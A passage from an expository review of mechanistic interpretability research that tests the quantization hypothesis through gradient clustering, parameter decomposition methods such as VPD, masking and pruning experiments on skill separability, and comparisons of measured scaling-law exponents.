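The sample was also small for this purpose. If the 10,000 tokens involved only the 1,000 most common quanta, the predicted frequencies would give the hundredth quantum about 12 tokens and the thousandth one. From the hundredth quantum to the thousandth, clusters shrink 12-fold with a slope of −1.08 and 17-fold with a slope of −1.24. With so few tokens per cluster, a handful of misplaced tokens could account for that difference. Leaving out tokens the model could have copied also changes the distribution, because it removes what may be one of the most common skills.

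Finally, a similar slope could come from word frequencies, which have a slope of about −1 under Zipf's law. If most clusters consist of predictions of a single token, their sizes may fall at roughly this rate even if the model has no discrete skills. A convincing test would have to recover known frequencies accurately and then show that cluster sizes follow a different distribution from the frequencies of the tokens they contain.

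### Clustering by features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager, Michaud and colleagues also clustered examples, but compared them using the features of sparse autoencoders. These features often respond to properties of the text that people can name, which makes it easier to see why two examples belong together. For each cluster, the researchers estimated which features mattered most for the predictions and how those features influenced one another. They automated the procedure and applied it to thousands of clusters from a small Pythia model.

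One cluster can depend on many features, and one feature can contribute to many clusters. This is more realistic than one module per cluster, but the quality of the features depends on the autoencoder that produced them. Researchers decide in advance how many features an autoencoder can have, and this choice affects what the features represent. In a larger autoencoder, several narrower features often replace a broad one, a problem known as feature splitting. For example, a small autoencoder might have one feature for closing brackets, while a larger one has separate features for brackets in computer code, formulas and citations.

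In the extreme case, an autoencoder could use a separate feature for every training example, and its features would then catalogue the data instead of describing the model. QDG has a similar problem, because requesting 800 clusters instead of 400 produces narrower clusters.

### Splitting the weights instead of the examples

Parameter decomposition expresses the model's weights as a sum of many parts and tries to choose those parts so that each prediction needs only a few. Since a prediction can use several parts, token D in the example above would not have to belong to a single group.

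Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in 2025. Each part in APD contains as many numbers as the entire network, so 1,000 parts for the smallest Pythia model would require at least 19 billion numbers. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, 2025) call APD impractical because of the computation it requires and its sensitivity to the chosen settings. Their method, SPD, requires less computation, but they demonstrated it only on models slightly larger and more complex than those used with APD. Another variant, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, is closer to QDG. It learns a set of directions in which the parameters can move and reconstructs each example's gradient from a few of them (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025).

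In 2026, a group at the interpretability company Goodfire and other institutions decomposed a complete language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call their method adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). It approximates each weight matrix *W* by a sum of simple matrices:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each term is a subcomponent that measures how strongly the input matches the pattern $v_c$ and adds a corresponding amount of $u_c$ to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can also describe computations on features in superposition.

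For each token, a second network estimates the causal importance of each subcomponent on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours solutions in which few subcomponents are important for any one token. It also requires that removing the unimportant subcomponents, completely or partly and in any combination, hardly changes the model's predictions.

Requiring this for every combination is much stricter than requiring it only when all of them are removed at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a certain output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a researcher who tried only that would conclude that neither matters, even though removing either one alone changes the output by 5. VPD therefore tries random combinations and searches for the most damaging ones.

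### What VPD found

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters and was trained on a subset of the Pile. VPD could have used up to 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of them were important for a given token.

Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, but a quantum might consist of many subcomponents in different matrices, so the average token doesn't necessarily depend on 205 quanta. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to combine subcomponents that are often important for the same tokens, but they seldom used it because most subcomponents were easy enough to interpret individually.

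Some subcomponents matter for almost every token. Two in the second attention layer together direct attention to the most recent tokens, and they matter for 97 and almost 100 per cent of tokens. Clustering examples would not reveal such a mechanism, because the mechanism isn't specific to any group of examples. The two subcomponents also span several attention heads, so a search for one responsible head would have found only part of the mechanism.

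The number of units behind a single prediction also depends on how strict the test is. After "< u , v", the model gives the correct closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 subcomponents that were enough to predict this bracket when they switched the others off in the usual way. The same set failed completely when they searched for the worst combination of other subcomponents to switch off. For the similar prediction of ">" right after "u", the stricter procedure kept 162 subcomponents.

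Two of the 14 subcomponents were particularly influential. Removing both from the original model reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046 and made other closing symbols, such as ")", more likely. These two seem to help choose the right kind of bracket, while other parts of the model recognise that a closing bracket is due. Closing a bracket, which looks like a single skill, therefore has parts that a researcher can disturb separately.

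The decomposition is still far from complete. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with some importance for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations also made its predictions almost unrelated to the original's. Some of this damage may be unavoidable, since an adversary can add up many tiny effects that would never matter in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness to require.

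VPD also can't show whether the units are discrete. Its estimates treat most subcomponents as either important or unimportant for a token, but Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a subcomponent's actual influence varies continuously. The number of important subcomponents depends on the threshold chosen.

Opinions differ on whether the method works for larger models. Its developers said in their May 2026 announcement, narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), that parameter decomposition is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In September, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reported that VPD's decompositions of larger models were uninterpretable and of little use for editing, and proposed an alternative intended to scale better. Researchers have applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 Small, but that is not a decomposition of the whole model. The evidence for VPD's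 units therefore comes from a model tiny by current standards.

### Whether there is one correct list of units

VPD seems to avoid feature splitting. Suppose a mechanism contributes 10 to some output, and a decomposition replaces it with ten specialised copies that each contribute 10 in a different context. If the model used only the right copy each time, its predictions would stay the same. But VPD also requires the predictions to stay the same when any of the unimportant copies are active. With all ten active, they would contribute 100 instead of 10, so training discourages such copies.

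To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of available subcomponents. The model used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them every time, by a slightly different count from the one above. They compared this with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate a feed-forward layer using a large set of features. Of the features in a transcoder with about 4,000, 57 per cent had more than one close match in a version with about 32,000. For VPD, only 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest.

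Two decompositions of a model can contain different units even if they have the same number of them. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed the same trained model several times with different random seeds. For each unit from one run, they found the most similar unit in another run, then averaged these similarities. An average of 1 would mean that every unit had an exact counterpart.

| Units compared | Average similarity between runs |
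|---|---|
| Transcoder features, trained to imitate each layer | 0.81 |
| Transcoder features, trained to preserve the final predictions | 0.44 |
| VPD, input patterns $v_c$ | 0.52 |
| VPD, output patterns $u_c$ | 0.48 |
| VPD, complete subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, complete subcomponents before training | 0.01 |

The VPD runs overlapped far more than expected by chance, but they did not produce the same units. Transcoders trained in the usual way gave much more consistent results across runs, even though they split features. A method can therefore divide a model arbitrarily but consistently, so neither a stable number of units nor agreement between runs proves that a list of units is correct.

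Bushnaq and colleagues suspect there may be no single correct list of units, because many decompositions could describe the model's computation equally well. This would be a serious problem for the quantization hypothesis, which ranks quanta by how often a model uses them. Two equally faithful lists that divide the model differently can give different use frequencies, and therefore different values of α. The hypothesis needs a rule for choosing between them, or evidence that all good decompositions give roughly the same distribution of frequencies.

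### Line breaks

One cluster that Michaud and colleagues found with QDG consists of places where a text with a limited line length continues on a new line. Predicting these line breaks probably depends on more than one quantum. A model has to estimate the maximum length from earlier lines and keep track of the current one, although it sees tokens of varying length and not individual characters. It also has to guess the next word, which may require almost anything it knows about language. For example, if each line has room for 60 characters and the current one has 55, the word "but" still fits after a space, while "however" has to go on the next line.

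*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examined the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model much larger than the Pythia model. Haiku represented the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in a space of several dimensions, with similar numbers close together. Attention heads transformed this curve so that the model could compare the current length with the maximum and detect when the end of the line was near.

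Features extracted from the model covered the curve in overlapping sections, each active for a certain range of line lengths. If the curve represents lengths of up to 150 characters, ten features might each cover about 15 characters, and fifty features about 3. Both sets divide a continuous quantity into sections of arbitrary width, so neither is the correct one, although the set of fifty looks like a case of feature splitting.

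The Pythia model might predict line breaks in a simpler way, and its gradient cluster can't show whether the model represents line length on a curve. If it does, tracking line length could be a recognisable skill without being a quantum. A network could improve at it gradually by moving neighbouring lengths further apart on the curve, so that it confuses them less often.

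## Can one skill be separated from a network by masking or pruning?

VPD divides a whole network into units before anyone names a skill. Researchers can also start with a named skill and look for a subnetwork that implements it. If the skill is a separate module, the subnetwork should perform it without the rest of the network, and removing the subnetwork should eliminate that skill but leave the others intact.

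Neither result implies the other. If a network contains two subnetworks that can each add on their own, removing one leaves the network able to add. A component that every skill depends on can't add on its own, but removing it destroys addition along with every other skill.

### Learning a mask

One way to find a subnetwork is to train a mask while the network's weights stay fixed. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, gave every weight $\theta_i$ an adjustable score $l_i$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(l_i)=1/(1+e^{-l_i})$ turns this score into the probability of keeping the weight. A score of 2.2 means 90 per cent, a score of 0 means 50 per cent and a score of −2.2 means 10 per cent. At each training step, a program draws a random mask *m* with these probabilities and multiplies every weight by its 0 or 1. Training then adjusts the scores to minimise

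$$L_{\text{task}}(m\odot\theta)+\alpha\sum_i l_i$$

The first term is the masked network's loss on examples of the skill. The second is a sparsity penalty, with strength α, that lowers the score of any weight the skill doesn't need. At the end, the mask keeps every weight with a probability above 50 per cent.

Gradient descent can't train an on/off choice directly, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged. Csordás and colleagues therefore computed the network's output with the mask's 0s and 1s, but calculated the gradient as if the mask varied smoothly with the scores. They didn't allow fractional values in the mask, since these would rescale the weights and could change the function the network computes.

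### Ranking components

A simpler method scores each component separately and removes those with the lowest scores. In their 2025 work on narrow AI, Michaud and colleagues define the ablation score of a component *g*, such as a neuron with all its weights, as the change in average loss when they set its parameters to zero:

$$s_g=\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta)-L(\theta_g^*)\big]\right|$$

Here $\theta_g^*$ stands for the network's parameters after the ablation, and the average runs over examples of the skill. Calculating this exactly takes a separate test of the network for every component. The attribution score estimates it from the gradient:

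$$\hat s_g=\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}\cdot(\theta_g^*-\theta)\right|$$

One gradient is enough to score all the components, but the estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as a component is reduced to zero. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight as $(\theta-2)^2$, and training has brought the weight to 2. The gradient there is zero, so the attribution score is zero, yet removing the weight raises the loss from 0 to 4.

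Michaud and colleagues compared the two scores on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions, which are the numbers in the list that represents a token as it passes through the layers. Attribution scores are therefore a reasonable guide for pruning neurons but almost useless for pruning residual dimensions.

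Both scores also measure one component at a time. If two neurons can replace each other, each gets a low score, and pruning may remove both. A learned mask avoids this problem because training tests the weights in combination, but the freedom to choose combinations causes a different problem.

### Grafting a skill onto a pretrained model

The most impressive evidence for separability comes from fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model receives further training on one task. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked how many of the changed parameters matter. They built a grafted model, which takes a few parameters from the fine-tuned model and all the others from the original:

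$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

To find the mask γ, they started with the parameters that fine-tuning had changed most, then refined the selection over 100 gradient steps. Without those steps, very small grafts did much worse.

In RoBERTa, grafts of fewer than 8,500 parameters, or 0.01 per cent of the total, kept at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned model's score on every task with the larger training sets. On the sentiment task SST-2, the graft scored 92.4 per cent and the fine-tuned model 92.3 per cent. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the scores were 84.7 and 88.0 per cent. Comparing raw scores somewhat overstates how much the graft recovers, because guessing already gives 50 per cent on QNLI. The graft kept 91 per cent of the fine-tuned model's advantage over guessing. The pretrained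 model may already do better than guessing, in which case the graft recovered a smaller share of the gain from fine-tuning.

The grafted parameters don't perform the task alone. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the remaining parameters to zero instead of their pretrained values, the network failed even if it kept 90 per cent of its parameters. A graft is therefore more like a small adjustment that uses the network's existing abilities. This fits the earlier finding that tuning a few prompt tokens can adapt RoBERTa to such tasks without changing its weights.

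How well a graft works also depends on the training method. Small grafts worked after fine-tuning with plain gradient descent but not after fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a variant of Adam. They did work with AdamW when Panigrahi and colleagues added a penalty on the total distance the parameters moved. So two models can perform the same task about equally well even though only one has a small set of parameter changes for it.

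The results were better when the researchers fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once. The grafts for different tasks hardly overlapped, even with AdamW, and each helped mainly with its own task and a few similar ones. The MRPC graft helped with QQP, which also involves recognising paraphrases, but the QQP graft didn't help with MRPC. Combining the grafts for a group of tasks preserved about 70 per cent of the gains on that group, although the researchers had found each graft separately.

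Grafting can also protect a skill from later training. After a model was fine-tuned on QNLI and then on two other tasks, its QNLI accuracy fell from 88.0 to 67.5 per cent. When Panigrahi and colleagues repeated the sequence but trained only a small region for each task and left the earlier regions alone, QNLI accuracy was 86.5 per cent. This is evidence that the adjustments for different tasks need not interfere, though the method has to reset other parameters to their pretrained values before each test.

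### Removing a set of facts

A graft adds a skill to a network that lacks it. It is harder to remove something that a network learned in pretraining along with everything else. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, attempted this with small sets of related facts, such as that a café is a restaurant. They trained a mask to select weights for removal, with four goals. The model that remained should

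- spread its predictions evenly over the vocabulary when a prompt asks for one of the target facts;
- give the same predictions as before on other facts;
- give the same predictions as before on ordinary text;
- lose as few weights as possible.

The table shows the results for GPT-2 Small, averaged over seven sets of 11 to 19 facts. The search covered only the top half of the layers, and the percentages are shares of the maskable weights in those layers. The figures are increases in perplexity, with the original perplexity in the column headings.

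| Removed part | Target facts (162.4) | Other facts (73.2) | Ordinary text (37.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected weights (1.4%) | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights (1.4%) | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Selected neurons (4.7%) | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons (4.7%) | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Removing individual weights damaged the target facts and almost nothing else. The damage extended to 20 other phrasings of the facts, so the mask had not merely blocked one wording. Removing selected neurons, however, damaged other facts more than removing random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that superposition is the reason. Whether something looks separable can therefore depend on whether researchers remove weights or whole neurons.

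But when the researchers repeated the search with different random seeds, it selected mostly different weights for the same facts, so the model doesn't keep these facts in only one place. The masks had a Jaccard index (the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one) of only 3 to 4 per cent. Two random masks of this size would have an index of about 0.7 per cent, so the searches agreed more often than chance, but not by much.

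Bayazit and colleagues also combined masks from three seeds. For three of the fact sets, removing the weights in a single mask raised perplexity by 379 on average. Removing the weights in all three masks together raised it by 1,984, which shows that each mask had left some of the knowledge intact. Removing only the weights shared by all three raised it by 8. The searches seem to have found different places to interrupt the recall of the same facts, and finding one such place doesn't show where the facts are stored.

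Further training can also restore some of what a mask removes. In another experiment, the researchers removed knowledge relevant to 363 questions on a commonsense test, then fine-tuned the model on other questions. Compared with no removal, accuracy on the 363 questions was 14.4 percentage points lower when fine-tuning changed only the output layer and 3.6 points lower when it changed the whole network. Removing random weights instead lowered accuracy by 3.2 points in the first case and raised it by 2.4 points in the second, so accuracy was still lower after the targeted removal in both cases.

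### Masks that work on untrained networks

Choosing a mask is itself a kind of training. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They kept the random weights of image networks fixed and gave each weight a score. They then adjusted the scores by gradient descent, using only the 30 per cent of weights with the highest scores in each layer.

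| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained normally | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained normally | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random weights with a learned mask | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

The masked random network matched a trained network of similar size. Nobody would conclude that it had a module for recognising dogs before the search began. *Slot Machines* (2021) reports a similar effect on handwritten digits. A network made by selecting one of two fixed random values for each connection classified 97.0 per cent of digits correctly.

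Searching for a mask that performs a skill may therefore create the skill instead of finding it. Comparing the mask with random masks of the same size, as Bayazit and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out, because the random masks haven't been optimised. The appropriate control is to run the same search, with the same number of weights and training examples, on an untrained network with the same architecture. If that works equally well, we can infer little from the original result about what the network learned in training.

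The danger depends on how much freedom the search has. In the experiments by Ramanujan and colleagues, masks worked best when they kept between 30 and 70 per cent of the weights, where the number of possible masks is largest, and wider networks gave better results. Very small masks are less suspicious, but there are still about $2^{125{,}000}$ ways to select 8,500 parameters out of 85 million. For grafting, a comparable control would search for a QNLI graft in a model fine-tuned on a different task.

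Another check is to remove the weights that the mask selected and test whether the network can still add. If it can, the mask may have created a new way of adding from weights that the network uses for other purposes. If it can't, the network was at least relying on those weights for addition.

### Separate copies and shared parts

Csordás and colleagues ran both tests on networks that learned to add two pairs of numbers, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Because both sums use the same operation, a network could have learned it once and used it for both. They trained a mask on the first sum, then inverted it to remove the weights it had kept. They tested a feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes its input in steps.

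| Network | Weights kept | First sum correct | Second sum correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those in the mask | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | all others | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | those in the mask | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | all others | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would give 1 per cent accuracy. In the LSTM, the weights kept by the mask could still compute one sum. Without those weights, the network failed at that sum but still computed the other perfectly. By these tests, the two sums are almost completely separable. But the network had learned addition twice, once for each pair of inputs. It had divided its weights according to which pair the numbers came from rather than according to the operation.

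Such copies make it harder to count skills. A person would list addition as one skill, but the mask shows two modules, each useful for only half of the sums. The networks that formed these copies also had spare capacity. When Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled, it mostly used new weights for each task and shared weights between tasks only once it was running out of capacity.

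Networks also used separate weights for examples that follow the same rule. The researchers trained an LSTM to translate commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions, then fitted a mask to a set of commands in which "jump" appeared only on its own. This set still contained examples of every rule, but the mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action. The network apparently needed those weights to produce jumps in longer commands, so it had not learned "twice" as one operation that works with any action.

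*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) applied a similar test to tasks with two parts. In one task, a network gets four pictures of two shapes and has to find the odd one out. In three pictures, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The fourth breaks one of these conditions. The network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn a template for the combination. If it checks them separately, a subnetwork for "inside" should do better when the odd picture breaks "inside" than when it breaks "touching". The network without this subnetwork should show the opposite pattern.

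Many image and language networks showed this pattern, though most didn't separate the parts perfectly. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in language models. The test measures the difference in accuracy between the two conditions, so a network can pass even if the parts share many weights.

Transformers may be more likely to reuse parts, since they apply the same weights at every position in a text. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the other, it has to give the colour of one object from a list. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads. Both tasks require the model to pick one of several earlier words and copy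 it, though they look unrelated.

Deleting the circuit for names would therefore probably harm answers about colours too. But tasks can also share components because the model answers them in the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on a symbolic task partly carried over to a task in ordinary language. Because both tasks had yes-or-no answers, the comparison can't show whether the model shares the reasoning or only the final step. According to the paper, one shouldn't assume either that components carry over to a new task or that they don't.

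### Entangled skills in parity networks

The compositional parity task allows a cleaner test of overlap, because researchers can build skills with no logical connection. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of tasks that shared no task bits. Each family had three parities of three bits and a composite parity of all nine. The researchers then tried to keep the first composite task and remove the second by pruning the neurons with the lowest ablation scores on the first.

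After pruning, the researchers trained the remaining network for 1,000 steps on composite examples. That is too few steps to learn a nine-bit parity from scratch, so a network that recovers must have kept some of the mechanism. In many cases, even the smallest network that could still perform the first task could also recover part of the second. Some neurons had high ablation scores for tasks in both families.

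The result varied widely among networks with different seeds and widths. In some, pruning as much as possible while preserving the first task permanently removed the second, but in others the two remained entangled. Whether skills are separable thus depends partly on chance during training, so we can't learn what is typical by studying a single network. Michaud and colleagues conclude that skills are "often not perfectly localized" to components that one could prune, though they acknowledge that a better pruning method might separate them.

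They could make the networks more separable with a penalty known as group lasso:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_g\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each term in the group lasso penalty is the Euclidean length of one neuron's weight vector. For a neuron with weights 3 and 4, it is 5. A penalty on squared weights pushes them toward zero less strongly as they shrink, while the push from group lasso stays the same, so it can drive all of a neuron's weights to zero together.

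Michaud and colleagues trained the networks with this penalty for another 10,000 steps on the first composite task. They could then prune more neurons without losing the first task, and the second did not recover at any level of pruning. This shows that a skill can be made separable, but not that it was separable before, because the penalty changed the networks. The extra training on the first task may also have caused the networks to forget the second. Repeating that training without the penalty would show how much the training and the penalty each contributed.

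### Pruning compared with distillation

If a skill sat in its own part of a network, pruning should be a good way to obtain a small specialised model. The usual alternative is distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a large one. Michaud and colleagues first compared these methods on handwritten digits. Their large network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised 98.7 per cent of digits. The small networks had to recognise only even digits, with at least 97 per cent accuracy.

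For a given number of neurons, pruning with either group lasso or attribution scores needed fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, aggressive pruning could consistently reach 97 per cent accuracy, but distillation and training from scratch could not. It often worked best to prune quickly to the final size, accept a large drop in accuracy, and then retrain.

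For language models, the narrow skill was predicting the next token in Python code. The researchers removed 50 to 95 per cent of Llama-3.2-1B's neurons and 50 to 90 per cent of its residual dimensions, then retrained the pruned networks on code. They compared these with networks trained from scratch, either on the code alone or by distillation from Llama-3.1-8B. With the same number of parameters, the pruned networks needed much less data to reach a given loss. A group lasso penalty made the model easier to prune, but pruning immediately and then retraining was more efficient overall.

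Pruning probably did not isolate the model's knowledge of Python, since a randomly pruned model performed about as well after retraining. In one test, Michaud and colleagues removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions, choosing either those with the lowest attribution scores or a random selection. The model pruned by score started with a lower loss. After 5,365 steps of retraining, it had returned to the original loss of about 1.3 nats per token (1.9 bits), and the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301 nats.

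The advantage of pruning therefore probably came from starting with pretrained weights of any kind, which the distilled networks lacked. The random selection might also have done well because the scores were poor, especially for the residual dimensions, where they barely correlated with the true effect of ablation. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so the comparison doesn't show that pruning removed other skills.

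### Evidence from newer models

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for attention heads specific to mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming. Removing only five heads sharply reduced the targeted ability and left general language performance largely intact. The paper tested mathematics and programming on two sets of problems each, which makes it less likely that the heads merely handled the format of one test. However, general language performance is a lenient test of selectivity, because removing the heads is most likely to harm closely related skills.

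*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that removing a few heads can also significantly improve performance on particular tasks. Some components evidently interfere with a skill. An ablation score that uses an absolute value, like the one above, ranks both helpful and harmful components highly.

Larger cuts are harder to interpret. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed about 10 per cent of the neurons in models specialised for mathematics or programming, choosing those most specific to the task, and performance collapsed completely. In earlier work, removing about the same share of neurons brought Llama-3.1-8B to zero on four benchmarks, so the neurons chosen as task-specific may have been important for everything the models did. Fine-tuning recovered much of the performance lost in the main pruning experiments, which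 suggests that pruning destroys less than the scores immediately afterwards indicate.

Two skills may depend on each other even when they use different weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that the sets of weights for different abilities barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index below 0.033 for every pair, yet pruning the weights for one ability sometimes affected others. This can happen because a weight can matter to a skill without being among its highest-ranked weights, or because one skill uses another's output. In the same paper, Llama-8B-Instruct's ability to detect harmful text couldn't be removed cleanly, because pruning the weights for it caused catastrophic damage to the whole model.

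By contrast, *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports the strongest separation, with a separate set of parameters for each combination of a fact and a task, including in the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. Each set was necessary and sufficient for using that fact in that task. Removing a set caused damage that was mostly confined to one fact in one task. If the model kept each fact in one place and read it out differently for each task, removing the stored fact would harm every task that uses it.

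This could mean that networks store knowledge in much smaller units than people expect. Alternatively, the search may just find a place where each combination is easy to interrupt. The work includes a check meant to rule out sets that exist only because the search is so flexible. It would also help to know how closely repeated searches for the same fact and task agree, because Bayazit and colleagues found masks that barely overlapped even for identical facts.

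Skills may be hard to separate partly because masking and pruning remove individual neurons, heads or weights. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) instead removed directions of activity, which can each involve many neurons. A model could still draw logical inferences when only a few directions in a layer remained, and in certain layers, removing just those directions left performance on the control tasks intact. These results fit the idea that a skill is spread over many neurons by superposition but keeps its own pattern of activity.

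A subnetwork can keep a behaviour without isolating it. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) extracted subnetworks that give a model different personalities. Their scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 1.6 per cent, so each subnetwork still contained most of the model's other abilities.

### A test for a separable skill

A convincing test has to combine the measurements that most studies make separately. Take two-digit addition in a language model. Subtraction is a natural control, since earlier ablations in Llama-2-7B damaged both. Researchers would search for a subnetwork with one set of sums and test it on new sums in different wordings. The results should depend on why the search succeeded:

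| Measurement | Addition is separable | Addition shares parts with subtraction | The mask created the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, using only the subnetwork | good | good | good |
| Addition, after removing the subnetwork | poor | poor | good |
| Subtraction, after removing the subnetwork | good | poor | good |
| Addition, after the same search in an untrained network | poor | poor | good |

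If the model had a second subnetwork for addition, it would also keep adding after the first was removed, but the search in the untrained network would fail. Researchers could look for this second subnetwork by repeating the search in the rest of the model.

Researchers would also need to retrain the pruned model briefly on addition and compare it with a model of the same size that had never learned to add. If the pruned model learns much faster, part of the skill was still there. Repeating the search with new seeds should return largely the same weights, and repeating it on separately trained models would show whether the separation occurs in more than one training run.

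Finally, the researchers should decide before the search how much damage to subtraction they will accept. When Bayazit and colleagues left out the instruction to preserve other facts, perplexity on those facts rose by nearly 1,700, compared with less than 2 when they included it. A search designed to protect subtraction will tend to find the cut that damages it least, so the researchers should also test related skills that the search was not designed to protect, such as multiplication or counting.

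## Does scaling add skills in order of frequency?

According to the quantization model, a larger network has all the quanta of a smaller one, plus others that are useful less often. Nobody has a list of quanta against which to check this, and clusters of gradients gave only a rough estimate of how quickly use frequencies fall. But the model also predicts how the scaling exponent for data, $\alpha_D$, depends on the exponent for parameters, $\alpha_N$:

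$$\alpha_D=\frac{\alpha_N}{1+\alpha_N}$$

The data exponent is always the smaller one. Anyone who measures both exponents can test this relation without identifying a single quantum.

### Measured exponents

Most measurements come from fitting the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}}+\frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

*E* is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms give the loss from having too few parameters and too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.339 for parameters and 0.285 for data. The relation predicts 0.253 for data, which is fairly close.

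In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to 240 data points from the same experiments and got exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The predicted data exponent hardly changes, but the measured one is far above it and exceeds the parameter exponent, which the quantization model doesn't allow. The original estimates fit the quantization model better, but the refit is more credible because the data contradict the original estimates. If those were right, chance would produce a discrepancy this large with a probability below 10⁻³⁵.

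More recent measurements are less decisive. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three architectures trained on the same text: an ordinary transformer, a recurrent network (which carries a fixed-size summary from one token to the next), and a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. They trained each architecture at seven sizes, from about 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured the loss after five amounts of data.

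| Experiments | Parameter exponent | Data exponent, predicted | Data exponent, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.37 |
| Olmo, transformer | 0.252 | 0.201 | 0.213 |
| Olmo, hybrid | 0.226 | 0.184 | 0.219 |
| Olmo, recurrent | 0.183 | 0.155 | 0.227 |

The prediction fits the transformer well but not the recurrent network. However, the margins of error were too wide for Merrill and colleagues to tell the three architectures' exponents apart. For their main comparison, they set both exponents to 0.22 everywhere, although the quantization model, which they use to explain their results, would require a data exponent of 0.18.

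### How training could change the data exponent

The relation depends on the assumption that learning time is inversely proportional to use frequency. Suppose instead that it is proportional to $p_k^{-s}$. If a network sees each text only once, the amount of data is also a measure of training time, and repeating the derivation gives

$$\alpha_D=\frac{\alpha_N}{s(1+\alpha_N)}$$

When *s* is below 1, rare quanta take less time to learn than the original model assumes, and the loss falls faster as data are added. The table applies this to the refitted parameter exponent of 0.348.

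| Assumption about learning time | *s* | Time for a quantum ten times rarer | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversely proportional to frequency | 1 | 10-fold | 0.26 |
| As measured in multitask sparse parity | 0.81 | 6.5-fold | 0.32 |
| Quanta learned one at a time, each equally fast | 0.74 | 5.5-fold | 0.35 |
| Chosen to match the refit | 0.70 | 5-fold | 0.37 |

The third row, the extreme case of competition between skills in *Physics of Skill Learning*, comes close to the measured value. Training dynamics could therefore explain the mismatch without changing the hypothesis about use frequencies.

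The adjustment implies that networks learn rarer quanta from fewer relevant examples. If a quantum is ten times rarer but takes only five times as long to learn, the network learns it from half as many. That may be true, perhaps because earlier skills make later ones easier, but researchers would need to check it separately, because choosing *s* to fit the scaling law and then citing the fit as support would be circular. In the hierarchical parity experiments of Minniti and colleagues, *s* was 0.98, which would leave the data exponent almost unchanged.

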